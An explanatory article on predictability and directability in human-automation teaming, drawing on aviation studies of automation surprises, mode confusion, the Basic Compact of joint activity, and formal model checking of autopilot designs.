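# Predictability and directability in human-automation teaming

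## What do predictability and directability mean?

Predictability and directability are two properties that human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, look for in a machine that shares a task with a person. Predictability is how well the people working with the machine can anticipate its actions. Directability is how readily they can change those actions while the work is going on. Both terms apply equally to human partners. A driver who signals before turning is more predictable than one who does not, and an assistant who accepts a correction partway through a job is more directable than one who insists on finishing first. The ideas developed in aviation and industrial control rooms, and researchers have since applied them to robots and to software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf.

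An airline crew enters the route and its altitude limits into the flight management system, the computer that steers a modern airliner along its planned path. As the descent begins, the aircraft levels off where neither pilot expected it to, though no part has failed. The captain asks what the computer is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, credit Earl Wiener with observing in 1989 that the most advanced flight-deck automation often left airline pilots with these questions. According to FlightGlobal, aircrew folklore holds that "what's it doing now?" has been the most frequent remark between pilots since screens replaced dials in the cockpit. Researchers call it an automation surprise when automation does something its operator (the person who works with or supervises it, here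 the pilot) did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect.

### The tasks that automation leaves to people

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In *Ironies of Automation*, which deals mainly with industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) identified two jobs that remain: monitoring whether the automatic system works properly, and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it does not. She argued that both are harder than they look and that automation makes them harder.

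Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, and the output goes smoothly to its new level; with a beginner at the controls, it swings above and below the target. An operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again. He also doesn't know the current state of the process well enough. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must act at once doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the situation also demands more skill than normal operation. Directability therefore requires an operator who knows what to do with control, as well as a switch that returns it to him.

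Monitoring is, if anything, worse. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do that part of the job, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. A more serious problem is that no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, because the plant uses it to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the designers installed it because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see what standard to apply. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She concluded that where a person must follow the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even when another method would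 be technically more efficient. This is in substance an argument for predictability.

She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for the first symptoms until the fault is beyond correction. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, based his argument on accidents of this kind. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, and the crew then had too little time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

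Norman blamed such events on missing feedback rather than "overautomation", the usual diagnosis. He imagined the captain handing the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. For the captain, the flying is automatic either way, but a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably have remarked on it. Norman also described a 1979 crash that involved no automation. The captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated, and may even have died, on the approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer did not realise it because this captain rarely answered his calls anyway. The case supports Norman's view that the lack of feedback causes the harm, whether a person or a machine is flying. It also weakens his thought experiment a little, since it shows that a human partner may keep silent too. Norman's evidence consisted of three incidents and an analogy, and he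 was still planning the experiment that would test the analogy.

Norman's third incident shows that information can be visible to a crew without being useful to them. An airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel. All three crew members could see the wheel, but none of them mentioned it until the flight engineer had noticed a puzzling fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a Boeing 727 simulator, where the engineer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the accident report. Norman wanted automation to give feedback more like the running commentary of a good crew, but conceded that nobody yet knew how to build it. A warning for this fault would be easy to program, but it would not help with the next fault, which would involve a different system. Better feedback alone would also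 not restore the manual skills whose loss worried Bainbridge.

### From feedback to joint activity

Norman's remedy mostly concerns what the crew can notice. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, gave equal weight to what the crew can do about it. They named two properties that designers should build in from the beginning, observability and directability. They described observability as users being able to follow the machine's present activity and upcoming actions, and to relate both to the state of the process. Directability meant that users could redirect the machine fluently when they recognised a need to intervene. Christoffersen and Woods held that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because people adapt to machines that neither communicate nor cooperate, even though investigators tend to look for human error when such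 a system fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues similarly that the discipline's usual tools, such as training, procedures and automation, treat variation in human performance as a liability, yet few of them would work without that variation.

Klein and colleagues, including Woods, later developed a fuller theory. They extended Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to joint activity in general, meaning work in which several parties coordinate and each party's actions depend on what the others do. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms are not engaged in joint activity. They argue that joint activity depends on an agreement, which they call the Basic Compact, and on mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground.

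The Basic Compact is a commitment, usually unspoken, to work together, which includes relaxing some short-term aims to do so, repairing misunderstandings, and telling the others before dropping out. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with a convoy of two cars. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who has to drive more slowly than she would like and pass up a short but complicated route. If they have never confirmed the arrangement directly, small events can end it. Bob might see Alice turning into side streets, conclude that she is lost, and stop following her. Or he might take a wrong turn, and she might conclude that he now knows his way.

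Mutual predictability means that each party can predict the others' actions with reasonable accuracy, including how long those actions will take and how difficult the others will find them. Each party also has a duty to act predictably, with exceptions. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others that the usual expectations no longer hold. Mutual directability means that partners can deliberately change one another's actions as conditions and priorities change. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and can count on one another to share. It is why, when a relay runner shouts "stick", the next runner knows to reach back for the baton. Klein and colleagues regard common ground as perhaps the most important basis of predictability and stress that partners have to keep testing and repairing it.

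In 2004, Klein and colleagues judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They imagined that agents might one day take part as a young child does, literal-minded and poor at anticipating others. They cite a critic, Clancey, who thought "teamwork" and "collaboration" were the wrong words for machines and preferred "assistant". Klein and colleagues sympathised but kept the terms because they might help designers avoid surprises. That seems a fair use of them, since the claim that operators need to foresee and redirect what a machine does doesn't depend on the machine having commitments.

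Klein, Woods and others also drew up ten challenges for making automation a "team player", and most of the ten bear on this subject. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work with people, group them under three requirements:

- Predictability covers the challenge of being mutually predictable, and draws on the Basic Compact and on adequate models of the other participants.
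- Observability covers revealing one's status and intentions, interpreting the signals of others, and managing attention so that signals arrive.
- Directability covers taking direction and, on a generous reading, negotiating goals.

The two remaining challenges, collaborative planning and keeping down the costs of coordination, do not fit into a single category of the scheme. The scheme makes predictability a separate requirement, whereas Christoffersen and Woods had included "what they will do next" under observability. The separation is useful because a person may see everything a machine is doing and still misjudge what it will do next.

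People and agents also need to be able to predict each other. A good human colleague notices when a partner hesitates or starts to hurry, and adjusts. Few agents in 2004 could interpret such signals. An obvious goal was to build agents that could, and that would adapt to the operator's way of working. Klein and colleagues warned that making agents more adaptable also makes them less predictable. The more a system adjusts to its operator's habits, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust his own, since he cannot be sure what the system will have changed. They argued for this effect but did not measure it. A partial solution they describe is policy, which sets explicit limits on what an agent may do. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, and people can change them while the agent runs. The agent keeps some freedom within the limits, but this form of directability makes it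 somewhat more predictable, because people can at least predict where that freedom ends.

### A pump that always delivers too little

Predictability differs from reliability, which is how often a machine does its task correctly, although everyday speech conflates the two. For example, a pump that always delivers 10% less than its setting would have zero reliability, but anyone who knew about the fault could predict its output exactly and correct for it. To get 100 millilitres, they could enter 111, which would yield almost exactly the right dose. The joint performance, meaning the result that person and machine achieve together, would therefore be good. A second pump that delivers the correct dose 95 times in 100, and is otherwise wrong by an amount nobody can foresee, would be far more reliable but less predictable, and its user could not correct for the errors by changing the setting.

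Transparency is also distinct from predictability. It refers to information that a machine displays about its state, reasons, plans or uncertainty, and it is one way to provide observability. A flow gauge on the first pump would show 90 every time, so a newcomer would soon learn the rule. The same gauge on the erratic pump would show each bad dose as it happened but would not help anyone predict the next one.

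Real equipment can also be both reliable and surprising. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener wrote that the new cockpit equipment worked "as advertised" with high reliability, but created opportunities for new and more serious human errors.

Much of the evidence on automation concerns the gap between how regular a machine is and how well a given person can predict it. Regularity depends only on the machine, while prediction also depends on the person. The pump follows a fixed rule, so it is perfectly regular, but an operator who has never heard of the 10% shortfall gets every dose wrong. A machine's regularity limits how well anyone can predict it, and people can do much worse than that limit allows. Klein and colleagues describe a flight computer that deletes the altitude limits already entered for an approach whenever the pilot changes the runway. The rule never varies,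 but experienced pilots still failed to foresee the deletion, presumably because a human colleague would have known that the limits still applied.

People predict what a system will do using a mental model, an internal account of how the system works. Norman thought that people build this model entirely from what they learn from the equipment, its surroundings and the instructions, so after sending a command to an automatic device, they can update the model only through the feedback they receive. When team members have overlapping models of the task, the equipment and one another, researchers call this a shared mental model.

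Operators find it especially hard to maintain an accurate mental model of a machine with several modes. A mode is a setting that determines how the machine responds to a given input or situation. If entering 5 on an infusion pump means 5 millilitres per dose in one mode and 5 millilitres per hour in another, an operator who knows both rules can still make a serious mistake by losing track of which one applies. Mode awareness is knowing which mode is active, what it is doing and what it will do next.

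A person's expectations of a machine also affect how much they leave to it. Trust is an attitude, the person's confidence that the machine will do what they need. Reliance is behavior, such as leaving the machine in control or accepting its advice, and it does not always match trust. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless management was present. Bainbridge connected this with skill, although an outsider would have attributed it to distrust. In Bainbridge's account, the operators' job had become both boring and responsible, and it gave them no chance to keep up the abilities that the responsibility required.

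Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Poor calibration can lead to complacency, which means checking automation less often than its actual failure rate and the stakes warrant. Norman's 1989 paper stressed feedback, but his later essay on self-driving cars restated the argument in terms of complacency. It argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors come to expect that it will do its job. People can also trust automation too little. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which joint performance was worse with a computer aid than without one, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

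## Why are trained pilots surprised by cockpit automation?

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, looked for the causes of automation surprises, such as the deletion of altitude limits after a runway change. They asked airline pilots to describe surprises they had experienced, watched crews in training, and then had 20 pilots fly a simulated flight that included the situations that had seemed to cause the most trouble.

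### How flight modes change

The pilots flew, or were learning to fly, the Boeing 737-300. It has a "glass cockpit", in which screens have replaced most of the dials, and its crews can fly much of a trip by giving instructions to the flight management system instead of moving the controls. They can type a route, with its altitudes and speeds, into a keyboard unit with a small screen. Once they engage the vertical and lateral navigation modes, the computer works through these targets in order without further instruction. They can also use a panel of knobs and buttons to set a single heading, speed or altitude, and then engage a mode that reaches and holds it. The panel is quicker, which matters near an airport, where controllers may want a change at once. Together, the keyboard unit and the panel give a crew at least five ways to change altitude.

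The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, has its own modes. To find out which modes are active, pilots read the mode annunciations, short labels such as "N1" and "THR HOLD" on the attitude display. The targets appear elsewhere, some on the panel and some on a page of the keyboard unit that may not be open. The panel and the keyboard unit also interact. For example, the computer will not begin a descent that the crew has typed into the keyboard unit unless they have also dialled a lower altitude on the panel. Sarter and Woods found that pilots nevertheless thought of the two as separate systems, and went back to the panel when things became complicated.

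Pilots can select a new mode, but the mode can also change without an immediate command. When the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches to a mode that holds that altitude, and the crew must engage a climb mode again to climb further. Designers also built in protections that change the mode. If a pilot selects vertical speed mode and sets a climb rate too steep for the aircraft to maintain its airspeed, the system switches to level change mode to keep the speed safe. The rate of climb may then change sharply although neither pilot has touched anything.

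Even a deliberate action can have different effects at different moments. On the Airbus A320, a pilot can start an "open descent" by dialling in a lower altitude and then pulling the knob. The engines go to idle and the aircraft keeps its speed by pitching down, regardless of any altitude limits programmed for the approach. But if the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, dialling in the lower one starts the open descent without the pull. According to Sarter and Woods, this contributed to a crash at Bangalore, where the crew did not discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact.

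### The surprises pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. The respondents had flown the type for 944 hours on average, but 67% of them agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it still had modes and features they did not understand. Only 19 respondents had flown another glass-cockpit aircraft before. Of those, 11% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand, compared with 54% of the rest. The percentages are less useful than the descriptions that came with them, because few pilots replied and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to do so.

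More descriptions concerned vertical navigation than any other topic. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what it did to follow that path. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet when a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They leveled off but left 31,000 in the computer. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they worked out why, their airspeed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. They started the descent themselves, and the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

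Other surprises arose because the computer did not copy a new entry from one page of the keyboard unit to another. If a crew enters a slower speed on the cruise page, that speed does not reach the descent page, so the aircraft may speed up as it starts down, when the pilots expect it to slow. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded, most often a switch out of vertical speed mode.

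There were also 54 reports about data entry, mostly because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. An altitude limit typed in a format that one version accepted might be rejected on another aircraft of the same type, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not help the pilot find the right format. Each version was consistent, but pilots who moved between aircraft had to remember three sets of rules.

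Sarter and Woods then observed ten crews during 15 training sessions. The crews soon became competent at basic operations. In the later sessions, their errors and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system worked together. For instance, a pilot who could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal takeoff might struggle to apply that knowledge to an aborted takeoff.

### Twenty pilots and an aborted takeoff

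Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots for the experiment. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for the aircraft and had no glass-cockpit hours. Each pilot flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a stationary trainer with the aircraft's working instruments, while an instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. The pilots had to deal with changes of plan and equipment failures. During quiet stretches, the researchers asked them what they expected the system to do next, or what they would do in situations there was no time to simulate.

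Routine work went well. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with any of the standard tasks, such as changing the route, building a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach. But more than 14 showed gaps in each of seven other tasks:

- aborting a takeoff at 40 knots
- predicting the mode annunciations during takeoff
- knowing when the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, becomes available
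- getting out of the automatic approach mode
- explaining how two kinds of automatic descent control speed
- knowing where each of those descents ends
- describing what happens if the aircraft loses the glideslope, the radio signal that guides it down to the runway

To begin a takeoff, the pilot pushes the thrust levers forward and presses a button, and the autothrottle then advances them to takeoff thrust. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle keeps driving the levers towards that setting. From 64 knots it leaves them where they are, and the pilot can move them. A pilot who wants to abort the takeoff at 40 knots must therefore disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back.

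Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull back the levers, use reverse thrust and brake manually, and did not mention the autothrottle. When the researchers asked whether they would disconnect it, three realised they had missed a step. Two others were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand, just in case. The other four pilots disconnected the autothrottle without prompting, but one of them did so because he thought it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he left it out.

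The mode annunciations are meant to help pilots follow this sequence. "N1" means the autothrottle is driving the levers to takeoff thrust, and "THR HOLD" means the pilot can now move them. Only five pilots predicted both annunciations. Nine expected only "N1", three expected only "THR HOLD", and three could not predict either.

Sarter and Woods judged that 13 of the 20 did not understand how the autothrottle controls the aircraft during takeoff. Another three understood it and could describe it afterwards, but had not used that knowledge when planning an abort. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which means that a person can recite the facts but does not recall them when they matter. The pilots only had to describe the abort, so the experiment does not show how many would have lost control of the thrust in a real one. The two who had suggested holding the levers back still argued afterwards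 that this would work. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to hold them.

The approach mode caused a different problem because many pilots did not know how to direct it. Once the aircraft has captured the radio signals that guide it to the runway, pilots can no longer leave the mode by engaging another one. They must press the go-around buttons, turn off the autopilot and both flight directors (which provide the steering cues on the displays), or retune a radio. Three pilots knew all three methods, and seven knew none. Another seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. Six pilots thought they could press the approach button again. If a controller ordered an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft, the pilots would have no time to experiment.

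The researchers also cut off the glideslope signal during the final descent. The only sign on the main attitude display was that the glideslope indicator and steering bars disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to realise anything was wrong, even though they were looking at that display. About half could say what the aircraft would do without the signal.

These results are not error rates for airline flying, because Sarter and Woods chose situations that other pilots found difficult and packed events that seldom occur on real flights into one hour. The trainer also lacked the motion and outside view of a full simulator, and pilots could not fly it by hand below 1,000 feet. The participants did not have a regular colleague who might have caught a missing step.

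In other respects the test was easier than real flying. The researchers told the pilots not to hurry, and their questions may have worked as hints. Sarter and Woods object to another research method, which freezes a simulator to question the pilot, because a question can remind pilots of knowledge they would not otherwise have used. Their own questions did not interrupt the flight, but a pilot asked about the autothrottle still learns that it matters at that moment.

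### What experience changed

Experienced pilots did better on some tasks, as these results from Sarter and Woods show:

| Difficulty | New to glass cockpits (of 6) | Experienced (of 14) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Using lateral navigation to join a course leading away from a radio beacon | 6 | 7 |
| Saying what happens if the climb is too steep in vertical speed mode | 6 | 5 |
| Describing how to program an intermediate descent to avoid traffic | 5 | 0 |
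| Forgetting at least once to engage a mode after entering a new target | 5 | 2 |
| Engaging the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude | 3 | 5 |

Pilots enter new targets on every flight, so they get plenty of practice at engaging the matching mode. If they forget, the aircraft does not respond and they can find out why. But they rarely have to abort a takeoff at 40 knots. Sarter and Woods found no major difference between newcomers and experienced pilots on the seven tasks that troubled most pilots. With only six newcomers, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits had not closed these gaps for most of the experienced pilots.

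Experience did affect how pilots chose between modes. When asked to join the course leading away from the beacon soon after takeoff, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots preferred the panel, which is faster and lets them keep looking outside. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 11 of the 14 reprogrammed the computer through the keyboard unit. They had time to do so at that altitude, and they explained that switching between vertical navigation and another descent mode would have made the active modes and targets harder to track.

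Sarter and Woods wrote that the newcomers tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation. Their figures support this only for the course away from the beacon, where five of the six chose the keyboard unit. All six used the panel for a climb shortly after takeoff, and five used it for the descent from 29,000 feet. The figures do suggest that the newcomers had not yet learned to fit the method to the time available.

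### More autonomous aircraft

With a simple device such as the infusion pump, losing track of the mode does harm only when the operator enters something. Sarter and Woods pointed out that a more autonomous system carries out long sequences of actions by itself, so it can also go wrong while the operator does nothing. The operator's error is then a failure to step in. An unsuitable setting may also have no visible effect for a long time, which gives the operator less reason to check it.

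The two researchers then studied the Airbus A320, whose automation acts with more autonomy and authority than that of earlier glass-cockpit aircraft. They published a survey in 1997 in which A320 pilots described surprises, and reported a full-mission simulation in 2000. Mode errors and surprises still occurred on the newer aircraft, but pilots seemed to have more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. The researchers suggested that this might be due to the system's greater autonomy and the closer coupling between its parts.

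*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) reports an earlier experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed how long a pilot can watch an aircraft descend in the wrong mode. The experiment reproduced a confusion between two A320 descent modes that investigators suspected in a 1992 crash near Strasbourg. Pilots use the same knob and display window to set a descent as an angle or as a vertical speed, and a button switches between the two. In the original design, an angle of 3.2 degrees and a speed of 3,200 feet per minute both appeared as "-32", although the second is a much steeper descent.

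Johnson and Pritchett asked 12 airline pilots to fly landing approaches in a simulator by choosing a descent angle and then monitoring the autopilot. They told the pilots the experiment was about when pilots would take manual control after seeing the runway. The first three approaches were normal. On the fourth, an experimenter acting as the other pilot engaged vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended at 3,200 feet per minute. The display labels correctly showed the new mode.

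One of the 12 pilots noticed the problem at once and asked for the right mode. Another took over after losing about 1,500 feet. Six waited until they had lost about 2,800 feet and were some 500 feet above the ground, which Johnson and Pritchett considered too low to avoid a crash. Four never took over. All 12 said the steep descent confused and worried them, but only the pilot who reacted immediately recognised that the mode was wrong. Some of the others asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, even though the autopilot was no longer following an angle.

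These pilots were at a disadvantage. None had flown an A320 or used the kind of head-up display in the simulator, which projects flight information onto a glass screen in the pilot's forward view. The display did not show the mode, the simulator gave no ground proximity warning, and the briefing had encouraged the pilots to look for the runway. They had also asked for the correct mode, so they had little reason to suspect the wrong one. The experiment therefore cannot show how often A320 crews would miss the error, but it does show that pilots can notice a dangerous descent without knowing what caused it.

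Across their studies of pilots, Woods and Sarter (1998) found in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from what the aircraft did rather than from the displays, which could have warned them earlier. For example, a crew might discover it when the aircraft flew through its target altitude without levelling off.

### Do pilots look at the mode annunciations?

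Pilots might miss a mode change because they do not look at the label, or because they look at it without understanding it. In the presentation *What's it doing now?*, Boeing human factors researcher Mumaw (2000) described an eye-tracking study intended to separate these possibilities. Sarter and Christopher Wickens at the University of Illinois and researchers at NASA also worked on the study.

Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers, flew a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and tested their mental models afterwards. Some events required the pilots to restore a lost mode, for instance after a controller directed them off the planned route. At three points, the researchers artificially changed a mode annunciation to see whether the pilots would notice.

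Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that the pilots they studied looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at indications of what the automation was set to do. The pilots often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when a mode changed automatically. At other times they looked at an annunciation but did not work out what the aircraft would do. The researchers attributed these failures partly to displays that made the automation hard to follow and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of its more complex modes.

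So telling pilots to look at the annunciations more often would solve only part of the problem. Mumaw argued that knowledge guides monitoring, because pilots can look for a change at the right time only if they know when it is likely. In the open descent described earlier, a pilot who did not expect the mode to change would have had no particular reason to check the label just then.

Eye-tracking also has limits as a measure of awareness. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 2007 study as evidence that looking at an indication does not guarantee understanding it. Operators may also be aware of information they have not looked at directly. The paper therefore recommends combining eye-tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots report or how they use the controls.

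### Why fixed rules can still surprise experts

Pilots cannot see most of the conditions in the rules that govern the automation. They see what it does when they use it, and may infer a simpler rule that fits what they have seen. For example, a pilot who had only practised aborting takeoffs above 64 knots would have seen the levers stay back every time. The pilot could reasonably conclude that pulling them back is enough, and would be wrong at 40 knots. Mumaw noted that complex automation can seem inconsistent to pilots learning it on the job. To this pilot, the autothrottle would seem to have changed its behaviour, although it had followed the same rule throughout.

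Pilots get few chances in ordinary flying to correct a misunderstanding of the automation. Airlines teach the basic modes in training and leave much of the rest to experience. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that pilots "learn the rest of the system on the line", meaning on regular airline flights. But situations that would expose a misunderstanding are rare on those flights, and Mumaw pointed out that pilots there have no instructor to explain a surprise and too little information about what the system is doing to work it out for themselves. Pilots can also get by with a few familiar modes. This is a sensible way to keep the automation predictable, but they may never discover what they have misunderstood about the other modes.

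As a result, experts can be unaware of gaps in their knowledge. After the simulated flight, one pilot told Sarter and Woods, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that surveys underestimate the problem because pilots cannot report misunderstandings they have not noticed. They found more problems in the experiment than their survey had led them to expect, particularly among experienced pilots. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the survey asked about ordinary flying and the experiment concentrated on difficult situations.

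Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users do not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They rejected the explanation they had heard from designers, that the equipment had "performed as designed" and the crews had behaved erratically. Erratic behaviour is a poor explanation when most of a group of trained pilots leave out the same step.

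The evidence for gaps in pilots' knowledge is more direct than the evidence for weak feedback. Researchers could ask pilots how the system worked and check their answers. Measuring the effect of feedback would have required comparing the existing displays with better ones. None of these experiments did that, though later studies have tested redesigned displays.

Teaching pilots more facts would not be enough, because the three pilots who understood the autothrottle still forgot to disconnect it. Sarter and Woods wanted pilots to keep practising unusual situations throughout their careers so that they would learn to recall what they knew when they needed it. Mumaw reported that Boeing was preparing training material on why each mode exists and when to use it, as well as how to operate it. He wanted pilots to have a "simple but complete" mental model, but automation with so many modes and exceptions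 may not allow a model that is both. Sarter and Woods also suggested fewer and simpler modes, though they acknowledged that customers' differing demands and the pursuit of precision and efficiency would make this difficult. Designers who keep a complicated set of modes can use formal analysis to look for likely surprises before pilots encounter them.

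## Can a design be checked for surprises before it is used?

In formal analysis, the analyst describes the machine and the operator's mental model as two state machines, and looks for a sequence of events that makes them differ. A state machine lists the possible states and the events that cause a change from one to another. The infusion pump described earlier could have two states, dose mode and hourly mode, with a button that switches between them. The operator's mental model is usually simpler. The analyst runs both on the same events, such as button presses and changes in the process. A surprise is possible wherever the two can differ in a way that matters to the operator.

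### Three kinds of mismatch

Degani and Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, set out what a user model and an interface must provide. They do not require the operator to know every internal state of the machine. The analyst first groups the states according to what the operator's task requires him to tell apart. For example, two internal states of an autopilot might belong together if the aircraft will level off at the same altitude in both. The user model and interface are adequate if the operator can always tell which group the machine is in and which group it will enter after the next event. Degani and Heymann define three ways to fail this test, illustrated here with the pump:

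- In an **error state**, the user model puts the machine in one group when it is in another. The nurse believes the pump is in dose mode, but it is in hourly mode.
- In a **blocking state**, the operator can trigger a change that is missing from the user model. Holding the button down switches the pump off, but the manual does not mention this.
- In an **augmenting state**, the user model contains a change that the machine will not make. According to the manual, the button always changes the mode, but the pump ignores it during a dose.

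Better training can correct a user's wrong model of a system, but it cannot help if the same action has different results depending on something the interface does not show. Barshi, Degani and colleagues used a small state model in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* to show that the 737 MAX had this problem. An electric motor adjusted the aircraft's tail to hold the nose up or down. If the autopilot wrongly drove the nose down, the pilot could pull back on the control column, which triggered a switch under the floor that stopped the motor. But a second system, MCAS, could also drive the nose down, and it disabled that switch while it was active. A pilot who did not know which system was moving the tail could not predict whether pulling back would stop it.

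Barshi and colleagues describe the result as behaviour that is fully predictable to the designer but looks random to the pilot. They built their model after two fatal accidents, in 2018 and 2019, so they already knew which part of the system to examine. They argue that the same analysis could have exposed the conflict during design. This is plausible, but a reconstruction cannot show that designers would have thought to model that switch.

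### An altitude capture that failed

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, worked through a smaller example in full. He took it from "Oops, it didn't arm", a 1995 paper by Everett Palmer of NASA. It was one of five altitude deviations that researchers observed while twenty-two airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

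To climb to a new altitude, the pilot selects a pitch mode and decides whether to arm altitude capture. The VERT SPD pitch mode holds a set rate of climb, while IAS holds a set airspeed. Arming altitude capture makes the autopilot level off at the altitude on the dial. Without it, the climb continues indefinitely. When the aircraft gets close to the target, the autopilot automatically switches to a third pitch mode, ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. At the same moment, it disarms altitude capture, which is no longer needed while ALT CAP is active. If the pilot then selects VERT SPD or IAS, the aircraft leaves ALT CAP, and the autopilot will not stop the climb because altitude capture is disarmed.

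In Palmer's example, a controller cleared the crew to climb from 2,100 feet to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000, which armed altitude capture, and began climbing in VERT SPD at about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet, he changed to IAS. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to ALT CAP. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back in VERT SPD. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

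The captain's explanation was wrong. Altitude capture had armed, and he had cancelled the level-off himself by turning the wheel. More careful monitoring would hardly have helped. In *Palmer’s Kill the Capture Event*, a step-by-step outline of the incident, the pilot checks the mode annunciations before reaching for the wheel, and the mode changes while he is reaching.

### Searching every state

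Rushby could not know what that captain believed, so he wrote down a mental model that a pilot might plausibly hold. In this model, altitude capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its target or the pilot disarms it. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) draw the same model with three states: holding an altitude, capture active, and capture not active. Their diagram of the autopilot has four states because it splits "capture active" into the armed state and ALT CAP. The extra state does not in itself create a surprise, because a pilot can safely ignore ALT CAP as long as the aircraft responds to him the same way in both states.

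To find out whether it does, Rushby used a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach. His was Murφ, from Stanford University. It applies the possible events in every order until it finds a violation of a stated condition or has no states left to visit. Rushby's condition was that the pilot should expect a level-off exactly when the autopilot is set to perform one:

*pilot expects level-off = (capture armed) or (pitch mode is ALT CAP)*

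Murφ found a violation in 0.24 seconds, on a computer from the late 1990s. It took three events:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Autopilot will level off? | Pilot expects level-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms altitude capture | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | No | **No** | **Yes** |

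The last row shows what happened to the captain, and it is an error state in Degani and Heymann's sense. Rushby already knew about this surprise, so finding it again shows only that the method can work. After Rushby repaired the design, Murφ found something nobody had told him to look for, which is better evidence for the method.

### Repairs that cause new surprises

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already studied the same autopilot by hand, using a list of design features that tend to confuse operators. One such feature is a mode change that the operator did not command, and looking for it led them to ALT CAP. They proposed keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft is holding its target altitude. The autopilot would then still limit the climb if a pilot selected VERT SPD near the target.

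Rushby made this change in his model, ran Murφ again, and found that the repaired autopilot disarmed altitude capture whenever the pilot pressed altitude hold, even far below the target. A pilot who paused a climb and then resumed it would expect the aircraft to stop at the altitude on the dial, but it would keep climbing. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, although they had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals of the design. Rushby then changed the model so that altitude hold suspended the capture instead of disarming it.

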